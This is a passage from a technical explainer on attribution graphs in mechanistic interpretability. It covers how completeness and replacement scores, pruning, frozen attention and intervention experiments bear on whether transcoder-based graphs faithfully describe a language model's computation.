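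Hanna and Ameisen use the same kind of calculation to measure how much influence a route carries. In their Qwen-3 graphs, they calculated how much of the prompt's influence on the output passed through planning features, such as those for "accountant". The share tended to be larger when a model correctly chose "an" than when it failed to. It was never large, and they think this is because many other features promote both "a" and "an". Their measure shows how important a route is, but an important route can still depend heavily on errors, as F2 does in the first graph.

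Taking absolute values can also make a node look almost fully explained when its activation depends a great deal on an error. Suppose a node gets +1.0 from one feature, −0.9 from another and +0.1 from an error. Its net input is 0.2, and the error supplies half of it. In absolute values, the error accounts for only 0.1 out of 2.0, or 5%.

### What the published scores show

Ameisen and colleagues give these scores for two replacement models of the 18-layer model, each with 10 million features:

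| Replacement model | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| CLT | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| PLTs | 0.78 | 0.37 |

These figures come from two graphs of a single prompt, apparently "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone". The researchers present the graphs as representative examples, and the prompt comes from a list they chose by hand while developing the method. A separate chart shows their averages over a random set of 260 prompts. Those averages also favour CLTs. Switching from PLTs to CLTs brought the largest improvement, while adding more features brought diminishing returns. The ranking therefore has broader support, but the gap between 0.61 and 0.37 was measured on one prompt.

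On that prompt, the two models have almost the same completeness and very different replacement scores. The length of the paths offers a likely explanation. On a different prompt, the analogy about Zagreb and Copenhagen, the average path from token to output had 2.3 steps in the CLT graph and 3.7 in the PLT graph. If errors supplied 20% of the input at every step of the CLT graph and 22% at every step of the PLT graph, the shares of influence traced back to tokens would be roughly

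$$0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60, \qquad 0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$$

These are close to the published scores, though partly by luck, since the path lengths come from another prompt. The calculation shows that a CLT can get a much higher replacement score without explaining any individual step better, because shorter paths have fewer steps where errors can occur.

This is an advantage only if the original network also takes the short route. If the network builds up the concept of Copenhagen over several layers, the CLT would score higher partly because it left out steps the network takes.

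### Pruning

Researchers often present figures and scores for a pruned graph. Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the top nodes that account for 80% of the total. They then score each remaining edge by multiplying its share of the target node's input by the target's influence, and keep the top edges that account for 98% of the total. This typically cuts the number of edges about 500-fold. They describe the thresholds as arbitrary, chosen by hand to keep the graph readable without losing important paths.

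Pruning doesn't remove a node's effect on the output, so the scores have to count the discarded nodes as unexplained. In a 2025 replication of the method, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and colleagues do this by adding the output of each discarded feature to the error node at the same layer and position before calculating the scores.

The cost of pruning is clear from one example in the original work, apparently the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA":

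| Share of node influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Removing the first 99 nodes lowers completeness by only 0.04. Going from 55 nodes to 27 lowers it by 0.12, because by then the remaining nodes are all fairly important. A graph small enough to read at a glance would therefore leave a large part of the computation unexplained, even with good transcoders. Scores from different papers are also hard to compare unless the researchers pruned their graphs to a similar size.

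Training choices also affect this trade-off. Lindsey and colleagues compared very sparse transcoders with less sparse ones whose graphs they pruned more heavily. For a given final graph size, they got the best results by training transcoders with an L0 about five to ten times higher than they ultimately wanted, then pruning the graphs.

The diagrams in papers are even smaller. Researchers select the features they find most noteworthy, group them by hand and draw a few boxes. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately do not measure how much of the output these diagrams account for, because the diagrams leave out necessary but dull parts, such as features that recognise a maths problem. This is a reasonable way to present a finding, but it means that a completeness score covers more than the explanation most people read.

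### Better fidelity without a better graph

The replication found two cases in which average fidelity and per-prompt scores did not improve together, so it can matter which one researchers use.

In the first experiment, Lindsey and colleagues fine-tuned a set of PLTs for GPT-2, a small language model. They trained on reconstruction error and the KL divergence between the original model and the uncorrected replacement model. They hoped this would preserve more of the relevant computation and make error nodes less important.

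| Measure | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Unexplained variance | 0.226 | 0.23 |
| Replacement score | 0.723 | 0.705 |

The outputs became much closer to the original model's, with a KL divergence almost 40% lower, but the replacement score fell by 0.018. Such a small drop in one experiment may not mean much. It is clearer that the large gain in average fidelity did not improve the graphs. The researchers suggest that giving reconstruction error more weight, or using another form of end-to-end training, might work better.

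One possible reason is that fine-tuning trained later transcoders to compensate for errors in earlier ones. This would help when the replacement model runs without correction, but not in a local replacement model, where the error terms have already corrected the earlier layers' outputs, so every transcoder receives the original activations.

The second case involves skip connections. A skip transcoder adds a plain linear map from the MLP's input to its output, alongside the sparse features:

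$$\mathrm{TC}_{\text{skip}}(x) = W_{dec}\,z(x) + b_{dec} + W_{skip}\,x$$

The linear map has no sparsity penalty, so it can reproduce the simple part of the MLP's behaviour while the features reproduce the rest. In GPT-2, skip PLTs had a lower reconstruction error than ordinary PLTs at the same sparsity, but their replacement scores were generally no better, and often worse.

Lindsey and colleagues trace the difference to how the two measures treat the linear skip connection. Its input $x$ contains contributions from earlier features and earlier errors, so it can carry those errors forward and increase their effect on later layers. Reconstruction error falls whenever the skip connection helps predict the MLP's output, whatever the source of the contribution, while the replacement score counts only the part that traces back to features and tokens.

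Reconstruction error and replacement score were still closely correlated overall in both GPT-2 and a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. But at a given reconstruction error, transcoders with skip connections had lower replacement scores, so reconstruction error was again a poor way to choose between designs.

These results support checking each graph, because a better average did not guarantee a better explanation. They also show that adding error terms is of limited help, since it measures how much is missing but does not recover it. Lindsey and colleagues report that in many cases they could not trace the important circuits because error nodes were so common.

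### What frozen attention leaves out

Error nodes account only for what the transcoders missed, not for the frozen attention patterns. For some prompts, where the model attends is the main thing that needs explaining.

Ameisen and colleagues demonstrate this with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". Language models often continue repeated text through induction, in which an attention head looks for an earlier token that followed the current one. Here, the second "Aunt" should attend to "Sally" because "Sally" came after the first "Aunt". The attribution graph has direct edges from features for "Sally" to the output, which correctly show that the model copied the name from earlier in the prompt, but not why it attended to that word. Earlier methods could explain this step in small models, so Ameisen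 and colleagues call this case something of a regression.

A multiple-choice question causes the same difficulty. The researchers asked when World War II ended and offered (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph attributes the answer "B" mainly to features for the letter B and for the text that follows it, and omits the step in which the model identifies 1945 as correct. The researchers then found three features that were active on correct answers and affected the model's choice, but the graph had not shown how those features directed attention.

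Neither score would reveal these omissions. An edge that passes through a frozen attention head still starts at a feature, so it counts as explained. With perfect transcoders there would be no errors, and the "Sally" graph would score 1.0 for both completeness and replacement, even though its only explanation for the answer would be that "Sally" appeared earlier.

The scores similarly don't account for inactive features. By default, the graph includes only features active on the prompt. If the model gives an answer because something suppressed a feature for declining to answer, the graph shows neither that feature nor the edges that suppressed it. A layer can also suppress older information by writing something much larger to the stream, which makes everything else smaller after normalization. Freezing the normalization denominator removes this effect from the graph.

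### Adding attention to the graph

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extend the graphs to explain where attention heads look. Before a head turns its scores into an attention pattern, its score for a pair of tokens is a product of what the stream holds at each of them. If $x_q$ is the stream at the token that is looking and $x_k$ the stream at the token it might attend to, then an SAE can write each one as a sum of features, with activations $a_i$ and $b_j$ and directions $v_i$ and $v_j$:

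$$x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i b_j \left(v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j\right) + \text{terms with errors and biases}$$

Each term in the sum shows how much one pair of features raises or lowers the score. The number of pairs grows quickly, since 100 active features at each token give 10,000 pairs for every head. Kamath and colleagues sort the pairs by size and examine the largest.

For the "Sally" prompt, this supplied the missing steps. Some heads first carry information from "Aunt" to "Sally", where a feature marks the word as the name of an aunt or uncle. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the attention calculation in a selected group of heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

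They had to make this change in roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, they had to change fewer than half as many. They suspect that other heads normally compensate when one stops attending to the right place. Freezing attention already leaves out the reason for an attention pattern. If they are right, it can also make the model look more dependent on a few heads than it is.

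In the multiple-choice example, the important heads tended to attend to tokens with "correct answer" features, especially when the context called for a choice between options. Kamath and colleagues confirmed this by weakening those features on the right answer and adding them to the wrong ones. The result supports the main idea the original researchers proposed but could not test with their graphs.

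Others have since worked on the same problem. A 2026 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online journal for Anthropic's interpretability research, applies this kind of analysis to a "fuzzy" induction head in poetry. This head responds to similar sounds at the ends of lines, whereas an ordinary induction head responds to the same word. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) looks for small, readable subspaces in the shared query-key space. A head gives a token a high score when query and key features line up within one of these subspaces.

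The extended graphs are still incomplete. A token's share of a head's attention depends on how its score compares with the other tokens' scores, so a high score alone does not explain that share. Kamath and colleagues can calculate every token's score, but they have no automatic way to find the important cases in which something kept attention away from a token.

Connecting the heads to the rest of the graph is also difficult because an edge between two transcoder features can take many routes through the heads, and the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. With 12 heads per layer and five layers between the features, there are $13^5 = 371{,}293$ possible routes, since a route can pass through any one of the 12 heads or bypass attention at each layer.

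To avoid this, Kamath and colleagues put SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans only one layer. They had also tried replacing attention with a transcoder-like component, and adding SAEs for attention outputs to a transcoder graph. In both cases, errors built up across layers until error nodes dominated the graphs. SAEs on the residual stream reduced that problem, but the edges then pass through the original MLPs, which are not linear. The graph explains more about attention, but its account of the MLPs may be harder to interpret and may apply only to the prompt being studied.

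## The case for testing explanations by intervening in the original network

An attribution graph implies predictions about the original network. In the acronym example, researchers tested such predictions by reversing the features for "Digital" and "Analytics". On this view, an explanation deserves trust to the extent that its predictions come true. Completeness and replacement scores can't provide this evidence, because researchers calculate them from the graph alone.

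*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) treats a graph as a hypothesis that becomes a finding only when someone carries out the intervention. In its example, researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and the graph showed a route through features for Texas. When they replaced those features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The researchers used the replacement model to choose the experiment but ran it on the original model, so the prediction would probably have failed if the replacement model had misdescribed the computation.

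### Why the test has to run in the original network

An experiment inside the local replacement model would prove very little about the original network. *DifFRACT* points out that it would agree with the graph by definition, because researchers extracted the graph from that model. Similarly, the corrected copy of $x^2$ from the previous section has the wrong slope, but testing the copy alone would not reveal the error.

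The original network contains no transcoder features to switch off, so researchers change what the feature would have written. They use the transcoder to find the feature's activation $a$ on the prompt, then alter the MLP's output $y$ along the feature's decoder vector $d$:

$$y' = y + (M-1)\,a\,d$$

Multiplying a feature's contribution by $M=0$ removes it, and multiplying by $M=-1$ reverses it. Applying a later feature's encoder to the altered stream measures the effect on that feature. The transcoder therefore determines the change and part of the measurement, but the original network does the computation between them.

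### Constrained patching

A cross-layer feature writes to several layers, so changing it at every one of them can count its effect twice. Suppose a feature writes one unit to the MLP output of layer 2 and one to that of layer 3, but in the original network layer 3 writes its unit only because it reads the unit from layer 2. Subtracting the unit at layer 2 then also stops layer 3 from writing its own. If researchers subtract another unit at layer 3, the residual stream loses three units instead of two.

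Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They choose a range of layers, calculate the altered MLP outputs for that range in advance, and hold the outputs at those values. The network responds freely only after the last layer in the range. In the example, the stream would lose exactly two units.

One drawback of the method is that it overwrites any knock-on effects inside the range. Suppose feature A excites B, B excites C, and C promotes the output token. If the range includes the layers of B and C, reducing A can't affect the output through them. The features for "Analytics" in the acronym example act mostly through groups in layers 13 and beyond, so their effect on "DAG" should level off as the range approaches layer 13 and shrink once the range extends further.

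Constrained patching is also nearly certain to confirm some predictions. The direct effect of A on B depends only on what A writes, what B reads and the fixed linear map between them, so the experiment is almost certain to confirm that edge, and certain to do so if the range ends at B's own layer. The informative result is whether C and the output token respond as expected.

An alternative, iterative patching, recalculates the features inside the range so knock-on effects can develop there. Ameisen and colleagues consider it less suitable for checking a graph, since errors build up as the transcoder repeatedly encodes and decodes the stream. They also freeze attention patterns in the original network during their experiments. Freezing them makes the comparison with the graph fair, but the test can't detect a feature that works by changing where the model attends.

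### What a successful prediction looks like

Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for "36+59=" has one set of paths for the last digit of the sum and another for its approximate size. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the features for the 6 in 36, the last-digit path weakened and the size path stayed mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98 instead of 95, with only the last digit wrong.

The graph correctly predicted which part of the answer would change, but not what it would change to. Adding 9 to itself would explain the answer 98, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. By the same logic, reversing the features for the 9 in 59 should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

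Another test used the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The graph has one path from the player's name and another from the words "plays" and "sport". Suppressing the features on either path strongly affected the answer "basketball" but affected the other path's features less, which supports the claim that the paths run in parallel.

### Comparing predicted and measured changes

Case studies like these check whether an effect has roughly the right form. To compare predictions more precisely, researchers can treat the predicted change $p$ and the measured change $m$ as vectors and calculate two quantities:

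$$\cos(p,m)=\frac{p\cdot m}{\|p\|\,\|m\|}, \qquad E=\frac{\|p-m\|^2}{\|m\|^2}$$

Cosine similarity measures whether the two changes point in the same direction. The normalized squared error $E$ also depends on their size.

| Predicted change | Measured change | Cosine | Normalized squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | (3, 4) | 0.96 | 0.08 |
| (3, 4) | (6, 8) | 1 | 0.25 |
| (6, 8) | (3, 4) | 1 | 1.0 |
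| (0, 0) | (3, 4) | undefined | 1.0 |

A prediction of (3, 4) for a measured change of (6, 8) has the right direction but half the right size. If the prediction is instead (6, 8) and the measured change is (3, 4), the cosine is still 1, but the normalised squared error rises to 1.0, the same as for predicting no change at all. A high cosine can therefore accompany a badly wrong size, and the normalised squared error is larger for an overestimate than for an underestimate by the same factor.

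When researchers compare many separate effects, they often use the Spearman correlation, which measures only how well the predictions rank the effects. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The Pearson correlation measures how close the relationship is to a straight line, so a few very large effects can dominate it.

### How well the graphs predicted effects in language models

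Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs on 20 prompts by switching off each feature in turn in the 18-layer model. They compared the graph's estimate of each feature's influence on the output with the KL divergence that removing the feature caused. Influence through all paths predicted the KL divergence best, followed by the direct edge to the output. The feature's activation alone predicted it less well than either, so the graph's connections add information.

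They then removed one feature, measured the change in another, and compared that change with the influence the graph predicted. The Spearman correlation was 0.72. Few pairs of features had a large predicted influence and no measured effect, or the reverse.

This is good evidence that the graphs identify which features matter to which, but weaker evidence about the details. The comparison used absolute values, so a graph that showed inhibition where the real effect was excitation would still count as a success. The patches covered the source feature's layer and the next two, so the direct effects on nearby features were almost certain to agree. Calculating the correlation only for pairs connected through other features would be a stricter test.

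To compare the local replacement model with the original as a whole, the researchers made the same change to both at one token position and measured how their internal states shifted at each later layer. Some changes were random, some followed the direction that a feature reads, and some came from altering an earlier feature. One layer later, the cosine similarity between the two models' shifts was about 0.8, and the normalized squared error was about 0.4.

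These figures are consistent with predicted and measured changes of the same size, since a cosine of 0.8 would then give an error of $1 + 1 - 2(0.8) = 0.4$. The typical prediction one layer on may therefore have been about the right size, with most of the error in its direction. However, a prediction 40% too small would give the same figures.

Over further layers, agreement in direction worsened gradually, while errors in size became what the researchers call catastrophic. They suspect the cause is the frozen normalization, which doesn't adjust when a change makes the residual stream larger or smaller.

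Larger dictionaries had higher average fidelity, matching the original model's next token more often, but they agreed less with the original model under intervention. They did slightly worse on the direction of the effects and worse still on their size over many layers. PLTs and CLTs had broadly similar cosines. PLTs had a lower squared error one layer after the change, but errors then accumulated slightly faster in the largest PLTs. CLTs had a much higher replacement score than PLTs but no comparable advantage in these intervention tests.

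### Features that switch on or off

Predictions can be wrong because an intervention can change which features are active. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied this in pairs of TopK SAEs on neighbouring layers of small Pythia models. A TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ highest positive feature scores as activations. The main pair keeps 16 of 32,768 features at each token.

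Suppose an SAE keeps only the two highest-scoring features, and the top three scores are 5.0, 3.0 and 2.9. An intervention lowers the middle score to 2.8. The third feature now ranks second, so its activation rises from 0 to 2.9, while the middle feature's activation falls from 3.0 to 0. A standard attribution graph keeps the original selection, so it predicts only that the middle feature's activation falls to 2.8. It misses almost all of the change in activations, even though its scores are correct.

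This happened often. Removing one feature changed the next layer's selection in 74–89% of cases across five public pairs. When the selection changed, the features entering or leaving it accounted for an average of 73–84% of the squared change in activations. Li calls the distance between a feature's score and the point where its selection changes its margin, and proposes a margin graph that applies the predicted changes to all the scores and then selects again:

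$$\hat{z}_{\text{standard}} = z + P\,\widehat{\Delta p}, \qquad \hat{z}_{\text{margin}} = \mathrm{TopK}(p + \widehat{\Delta p})$$

Here $z$ holds the original activations, $p$ the scores, $\widehat{\Delta p}$ the predicted changes in the scores, and $P$ keeps only the features that were already active. On the main pair, this reduced the median error from 0.739 to 0.121, where 1 is the error of predicting no change. (This error is the size of the mistake divided by the size of the true change, without squaring.)

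The problem depends on the type of dictionary and the strength of the intervention. In a pair of ReLU SAEs, whose activations rise smoothly from zero, the standard graph's error was only 0.075. On the main TopK pair, reducing a feature by a tenth instead of removing it gave an error of 0.017. Ameisen and colleagues use JumpReLU features, which also jump when they cross a threshold, but the number active at once is not fixed. Li did not test JumpReLU features, so the exact frequencies may not apply to CLTs.

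Li then wrote the predicted activations back into the model and measured its preference between singular and plural verbs. The more accurate description of the features gave a less accurate prediction of the output:

| Prediction | Median relative error in next layer's features | Mean error in output (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard graph | 0.739 | 0.146 |
| Margin graph | 0.121 | 0.285 |
| No change | 1 | 0.237 |

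In the output test, which covered 4,893 interventions, the margin graph did worse than predicting no change. This was because Li's experiment held the SAE's reconstruction error at its old value, although the error changes too. When one feature replaces another, the features' combined output can shift further than the network's activations do, and the reconstruction error moves in the opposite direction and cancels the excess. In the public TopK pairs, the shift from entering and leaving features was typically 1.25 to 1.72 times the size of the true change.

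A local replacement model also treats error terms as constants, so a correction that is exact for the original prompt can become wrong once researchers change a feature. The result also means that a prediction about features can fail even when the prediction about the network is correct, because a tiny change in the network's activations can change which features an SAE uses to represent them.

The errors grow as researchers change more features together or follow effects through more layers. When Li removed all 16 active features on the main pair, the margin graph's error rose to 0.670, slightly worse than the standard graph's 0.631. Across two layers, predictions that passed through the middle SAE's features had errors of 0.884 for the standard graph and 0.999 for the margin graph. A prediction that skipped the middle SAE and followed the residual stream had an error of 0.053.

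Running the original network again avoids these approximations. For 48 interventions at one token, exact recomputation took 2.93 milliseconds on a data-centre GPU, compared with 10.3 milliseconds for the margin graph. A graph is useful for choosing which experiments to run, but its predictions need not replace the experimental results.

### Tests on images and long conversations

*DifFRACT* repeated the feature-to-feature test on FLUX.1 schnell, the image model introduced earlier, using 86 graphs from its case studies. For each graph, it removed the 30 most influential features one at a time in the original model and measured the effect on the other 29, which gave 870 pairs per graph.

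| Type of target feature | Mean Spearman | Range across graphs | Mean Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.68 | 0.35–0.90 | 0.77 |
| Text | 0.55 | 0.32–0.73 | 0.74 |

The image average is close to the language model's 0.72, but the range matters more to someone relying on a single graph, because the average doesn't show whether that graph ranks effects well or poorly. The graphs also came from chosen case studies, so their results may be better than those of a random sample.

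The text graphs had a lower rank correlation than the image graphs, even though error nodes, which represent unexplained input, supplied on average only about 3.5% of the input to text targets, compared with 30% for image targets. The text graphs predicted the strongest effects well but ranked weak and moderate ones poorly, so a graph with little unexplained input can still be unreliable for its weaker connections.

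*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) tested graphs for conversations. The paper trained SAEs on the average of a model's activations over a whole turn, so that a feature could represent something like the tone of a reply and a graph would not need separate nodes for every token. It compared these SAEs with ordinary SAEs and a hybrid type on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model.

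One experiment tested the 40 strongest edges between layers for each of 300 conversations and each type of SAE, for a total of 36,000 interventions. Each intervention added a small vector along the source feature's direction at every token of that feature's turn, and the experiment measured the change in the target feature. The edge had the correct sign almost every time, and at least 95% of the time on every graph.

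That is a stronger guarantee for individual graphs than a high average, but the test was fairly easy. It used only the strongest edges, where a small error is unlikely to reverse the sign. It also used small changes, for which the gradients behind the edge weights are most accurate. The correlations between edge weights and the sizes of the effects were less impressive, especially for turn-averaged features, and fell as conversations grew longer, probably because indirect effects accumulate.

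The experiment may have understated how closely the edge weights and the measured effects agree in size. Der and colleagues multiply each edge weight by the source feature's activation, but in the experiment they added a vector of the same length regardless of that activation. Two edges with different weights could therefore have the same expected effect.

Attribution scores can rank connections poorly when they are calculated for a different intervention from the one used to test them. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) tested a model of fruit-fly vision with only 604 types of connection, few enough to intervene on every one. When Dhawan replaced each connection's signal with an average value, scores calculated for that replacement had a Spearman correlation of 0.872 with the measured effects. Scores calculated for setting the signal to zero had a correlation of 0.126 with the same effects. Both sets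 of scores identified the most important connections well, so the mismatch mainly worsened the ranking of the others.

### When the network compensates

A correct explanation can fail an intervention test because of self-repair, in which other parts of a network seem to make up for a part that researchers remove. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) argues that a component's importance depends on which other components are available. A backup may do almost nothing while the main circuit works and become important once that circuit is removed, so a weak effect from the removal does not show that the main circuit was unimportant. A graph of the undisturbed network would normally leave such backups out. The paper's method looks for them by removing the main circuit and checking which components then become more important.

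Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue instead that much apparent repair comes from counterweights that were already active. Suppose a signal adds 10 to the correct answer's score and a counterweight that responds to the signal subtracts 6. Removing the signal also removes the counterweight's effect, so the score falls by only 4. The network appears to have repaired most of the damage even though nothing new has switched on.

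They tested this on a task about factual judgments in four language models and found that 68 of 81 downstream directions followed a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

The response $E_r$ of unit $r$ changes in proportion to the intervention strength $\lambda$, with a fixed slope $\gamma_r$ that determines whether the unit opposes or reinforces the signal. Removing a component therefore tests only one arbitrary strength, and researchers would learn more by testing several.

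An attribution graph can include an active counterweight as a negative path, so a good graph should predict the smaller net effect. However, the usual influence scores take absolute values, so they would add the positive and negative paths together instead of letting them cancel. Predicting the effect of a backup that is inactive on the original prompt requires a further experiment.

### How the choice of experiment can favour the graph

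Researchers have a lot of freedom in designing an intervention. Ameisen and colleagues usually change a whole group of features and check whether other groups move in the expected direction. They try several ranges of layers and report the one with the largest effect. To change the model's answer, they often have to set features to negative multiples of their original values. They acknowledge that this validation is coarse and that the graphs make much finer predictions than these experiments test.

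These choices make even a mistaken explanation more likely to succeed. If an irrelevant group of features had an independent 10% chance of producing a convincing effect at each of ten layers, the probability of at least one such effect would be $1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$. The real figure would be lower because results at neighbouring layers are not independent, but the result from the best layer still needs a fair comparison. Researchers could repeat the search over layers and strengths with random features, or choose the settings on one set of prompts and test them on another.

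Coarse tests may also explain why the case studies look better than the whole-model comparison. Intervening on a group of features can make the right answer less likely even if the replacement model badly mispredicts how the network's internal state changes many layers later.

### When a feature works but lies on the wrong route

Changing a feature can produce the expected output even if the original network computed that output differently. Suppose later layers respond only to the first number in a two-number vector, and the network normally sets that number through a component that the transcoder failed to learn. The transcoder has another feature that is often active at the same time as this component and writes along (0.6, 0.8). Increasing the feature by 10 adds 6 to the first number and changes the answer. The experiment shows that later layers respond to this direction, but not how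 the network produced its answer on the original prompt.

*DifFRACT* includes a useful test of this problem. FLUX tends to draw some objects in their usual colour even when the prompt asks for a different one, as with a white stop sign. The researchers suppressed a feature for red together with three others. In one condition they chose these three from an attribution graph, and in another they chose the three most often active alongside the red feature. An annotator labelled the 240 images from each condition without knowing which condition they came from.

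| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 0% |
| Red feature and three chosen by co-activation | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Red feature and three chosen from the graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The difference between the last two rows in how often the colour changed is not statistically significant. Features chosen only for their correlation with red changed the colour about as often as features from the graph, so success at changing the colour is weak evidence that the graph found the right route. The graph's features did less damage to the object, which suggests that the graph captured something more specific. Of the roughly 33 objects the graph's features destroyed, 30 were blue strawberries, which came from one of the eight prompts.

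A successful prediction is more persuasive when correlation would not have suggested it. The graph for a cat feature included a text feature that was active on the word "dog" and inhibited cat features. Reversing this text feature alone did not turn a dog into a cat in any of 36 images, and suppressing the dog features alone did so in one. Doing both produced a cat in 36.1% of images. The combined experiment used different strengths from the separate ones, so it does not isolate the text feature's contribution, but a search for features active alongside cats would probably have missed this feature.

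Researchers can also test a path by blocking it. If A affects the output only through B, then reducing A while holding B at its original value should have little effect. If the output changes as much as it does when B is free to change, A must be acting through some other path, even if changing A or B separately had the effect that the graph predicted.

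## The case that matching outputs do not show a matching mechanism

A transcoder could reproduce every MLP output in its training data exactly and still compute those outputs differently from the network. Similarly, different sorting algorithms return the same sorted list, so you can't tell from the list which one a program used. Neither zero reconstruction error nor an attribution graph without error nodes, then, shows that the replacement model uses the same mechanism as the network.

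*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note with preliminary results, traces the problem to the switch from SAEs to transcoders. If an SAE's features are interpretable and add up to the activations, they validly describe those activations, even if awkwardly. A transcoder can meet the same two conditions and still describe the computation incorrectly.

Researchers have shown this in toy networks whose mechanism they chose themselves, so they know what a faithful transcoder should contain.

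### A transcoder that memorises one input

Olah's network has a single layer, which replaces each number in its input with its absolute value. Two ReLU neurons per number do this exactly, one for positive values and one for negative values:

$$y_i = |x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

In the training data, each number is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between −1 and 1. On this data, a transcoder with a tanh sparsity penalty learns almost exactly these neurons as its features.

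Olah then repeated one input, $p = (1,1,1,0,0,\ldots)$, until it made up 5% of the data. The correct mechanism uses three features on $p$, one for each 1. The transcoder learned an extra feature for the whole pattern:

$$y \mathrel{+}= p\;\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\,p\cdot x - b)$$

Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$. When the input $x$ is $p$, $p \cdot x = 3$, so the feature's activation is 1 and it writes $(1,1,1,0,\ldots)$, which is the correct output. If the three ordinary features stay inactive, the transcoder has one active feature instead of three and no error on this input. The network treats $p$ like any other input, so the transcoder has memorised something that the network has not.

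The ordinary features have to change for this to work, and Olah found that they had rotated so that they no longer responded to $p$. For example, a feature for $x_1$ could compute $x_1 - x_2/2 - x_3/2$, which is 0 on $p$ and correct when $x_1$ is the only non-zero number. But on $(0, -0.5, 0)$ its activation would be 0.25 instead of 0. Memorising $p$ is therefore worthwhile only if $p is common enough and the sparsity penalty is strong enough. Olah varied both and found that their product determined whether features that memorise $p$ formed.

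Language models are a harder case because they probably do memorise some text that recurs in their training data. If the model has memorised a whole passage, a transcoder feature for that passage is correct, but we can't tell from reconstruction error alone whether the model has memorised it or only the transcoder has.

### How the Jacobian exposes the difference

The Jacobian of a layer is a matrix that shows how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For the first three numbers at $p$, the Jacobians of the layer and of the memorised feature are

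$$J_{\text{layer}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{feature}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

If $x_1$ falls from 1 to 0.9, the layer outputs $(0.9, 1, 1)$ but the feature writes $(0.9, 0.9, 0.9)$. Changing $\lambda$ multiplies the whole matrix by a constant, so it can't remove the incorrect links between different numbers.

Olah also gives a more general reason to look at the Jacobian. For a ReLU layer, it is a sum over the active neurons,

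$$J(x) = \sum_{i\ \text{active}} d_i\,e_i^{\top}$$

where $e_i$ is the vector neuron $i$ reads with and $d_i$ the vector it writes. The sum stays the same if someone reorders the neurons, or doubles a neuron's input weights and halves its output weights, neither of which changes the mechanism. It also depends on which neurons are active together on each input, which the weights alone don't show.

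This suggests adding a term to the transcoder's training loss that penalises the difference between the Jacobians:

$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}}\|_F^2$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. Computing it directly would be very expensive, since a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has a Jacobian with 16 million entries. Olah's solution is to multiply both Jacobians by a random vector $v$ and compare the results. If the entries of $v$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, then

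$$\mathbb{E}_v\,\|J_{\text{MLP}}v - J_{\text{TC}}v\|_2^2 = \|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}}\|_F^2$$

In the example at $p$, the two matrices differ by 1 in six entries, so the full penalty is 6. With $v = (1,1,1)$ the estimate is 12, and with $v = (1,1,-1)$ it is 4. Two of the eight vectors made of 1s and −1s give 12 and the other six give 4, for an average of 6. Backpropagation can calculate the products of $v$ with the two matrices without building either matrix.

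In the toy network, the penalty removed the memorised feature, although the features for the first three numbers stayed slightly rotated. Olah has two doubts about using the penalty more widely.

One problem is gradient masking, known from research on adversarial attacks, in which a model matches the desired gradients without changing its behaviour much. A feature such as $\mathrm{ReLU}(100x - 99.99)$ has an activation of only 0.01 at $x = 1$ but a slope of 100. Features like this could correct a transcoder's Jacobian while adding almost nothing to its output or to an L1 sparsity penalty. Olah reports that a tanh penalty helps considerably, and suggests also penalising the size of each feature's contribution to the Jacobian.

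A perfect match may also be undesirable. If a network stores features in superposition, it might spread one feature over ten neurons that also help represent other things. When that feature is active, the Jacobian would show one strong effect for it and nine weaker ones from the neurons' other roles. A transcoder that reproduced all ten effects would be copying side effects along with the mechanism. Better agreement between Jacobians is therefore a good sign, but it is unclear how much agreement is enough.

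### Evidence from larger networks

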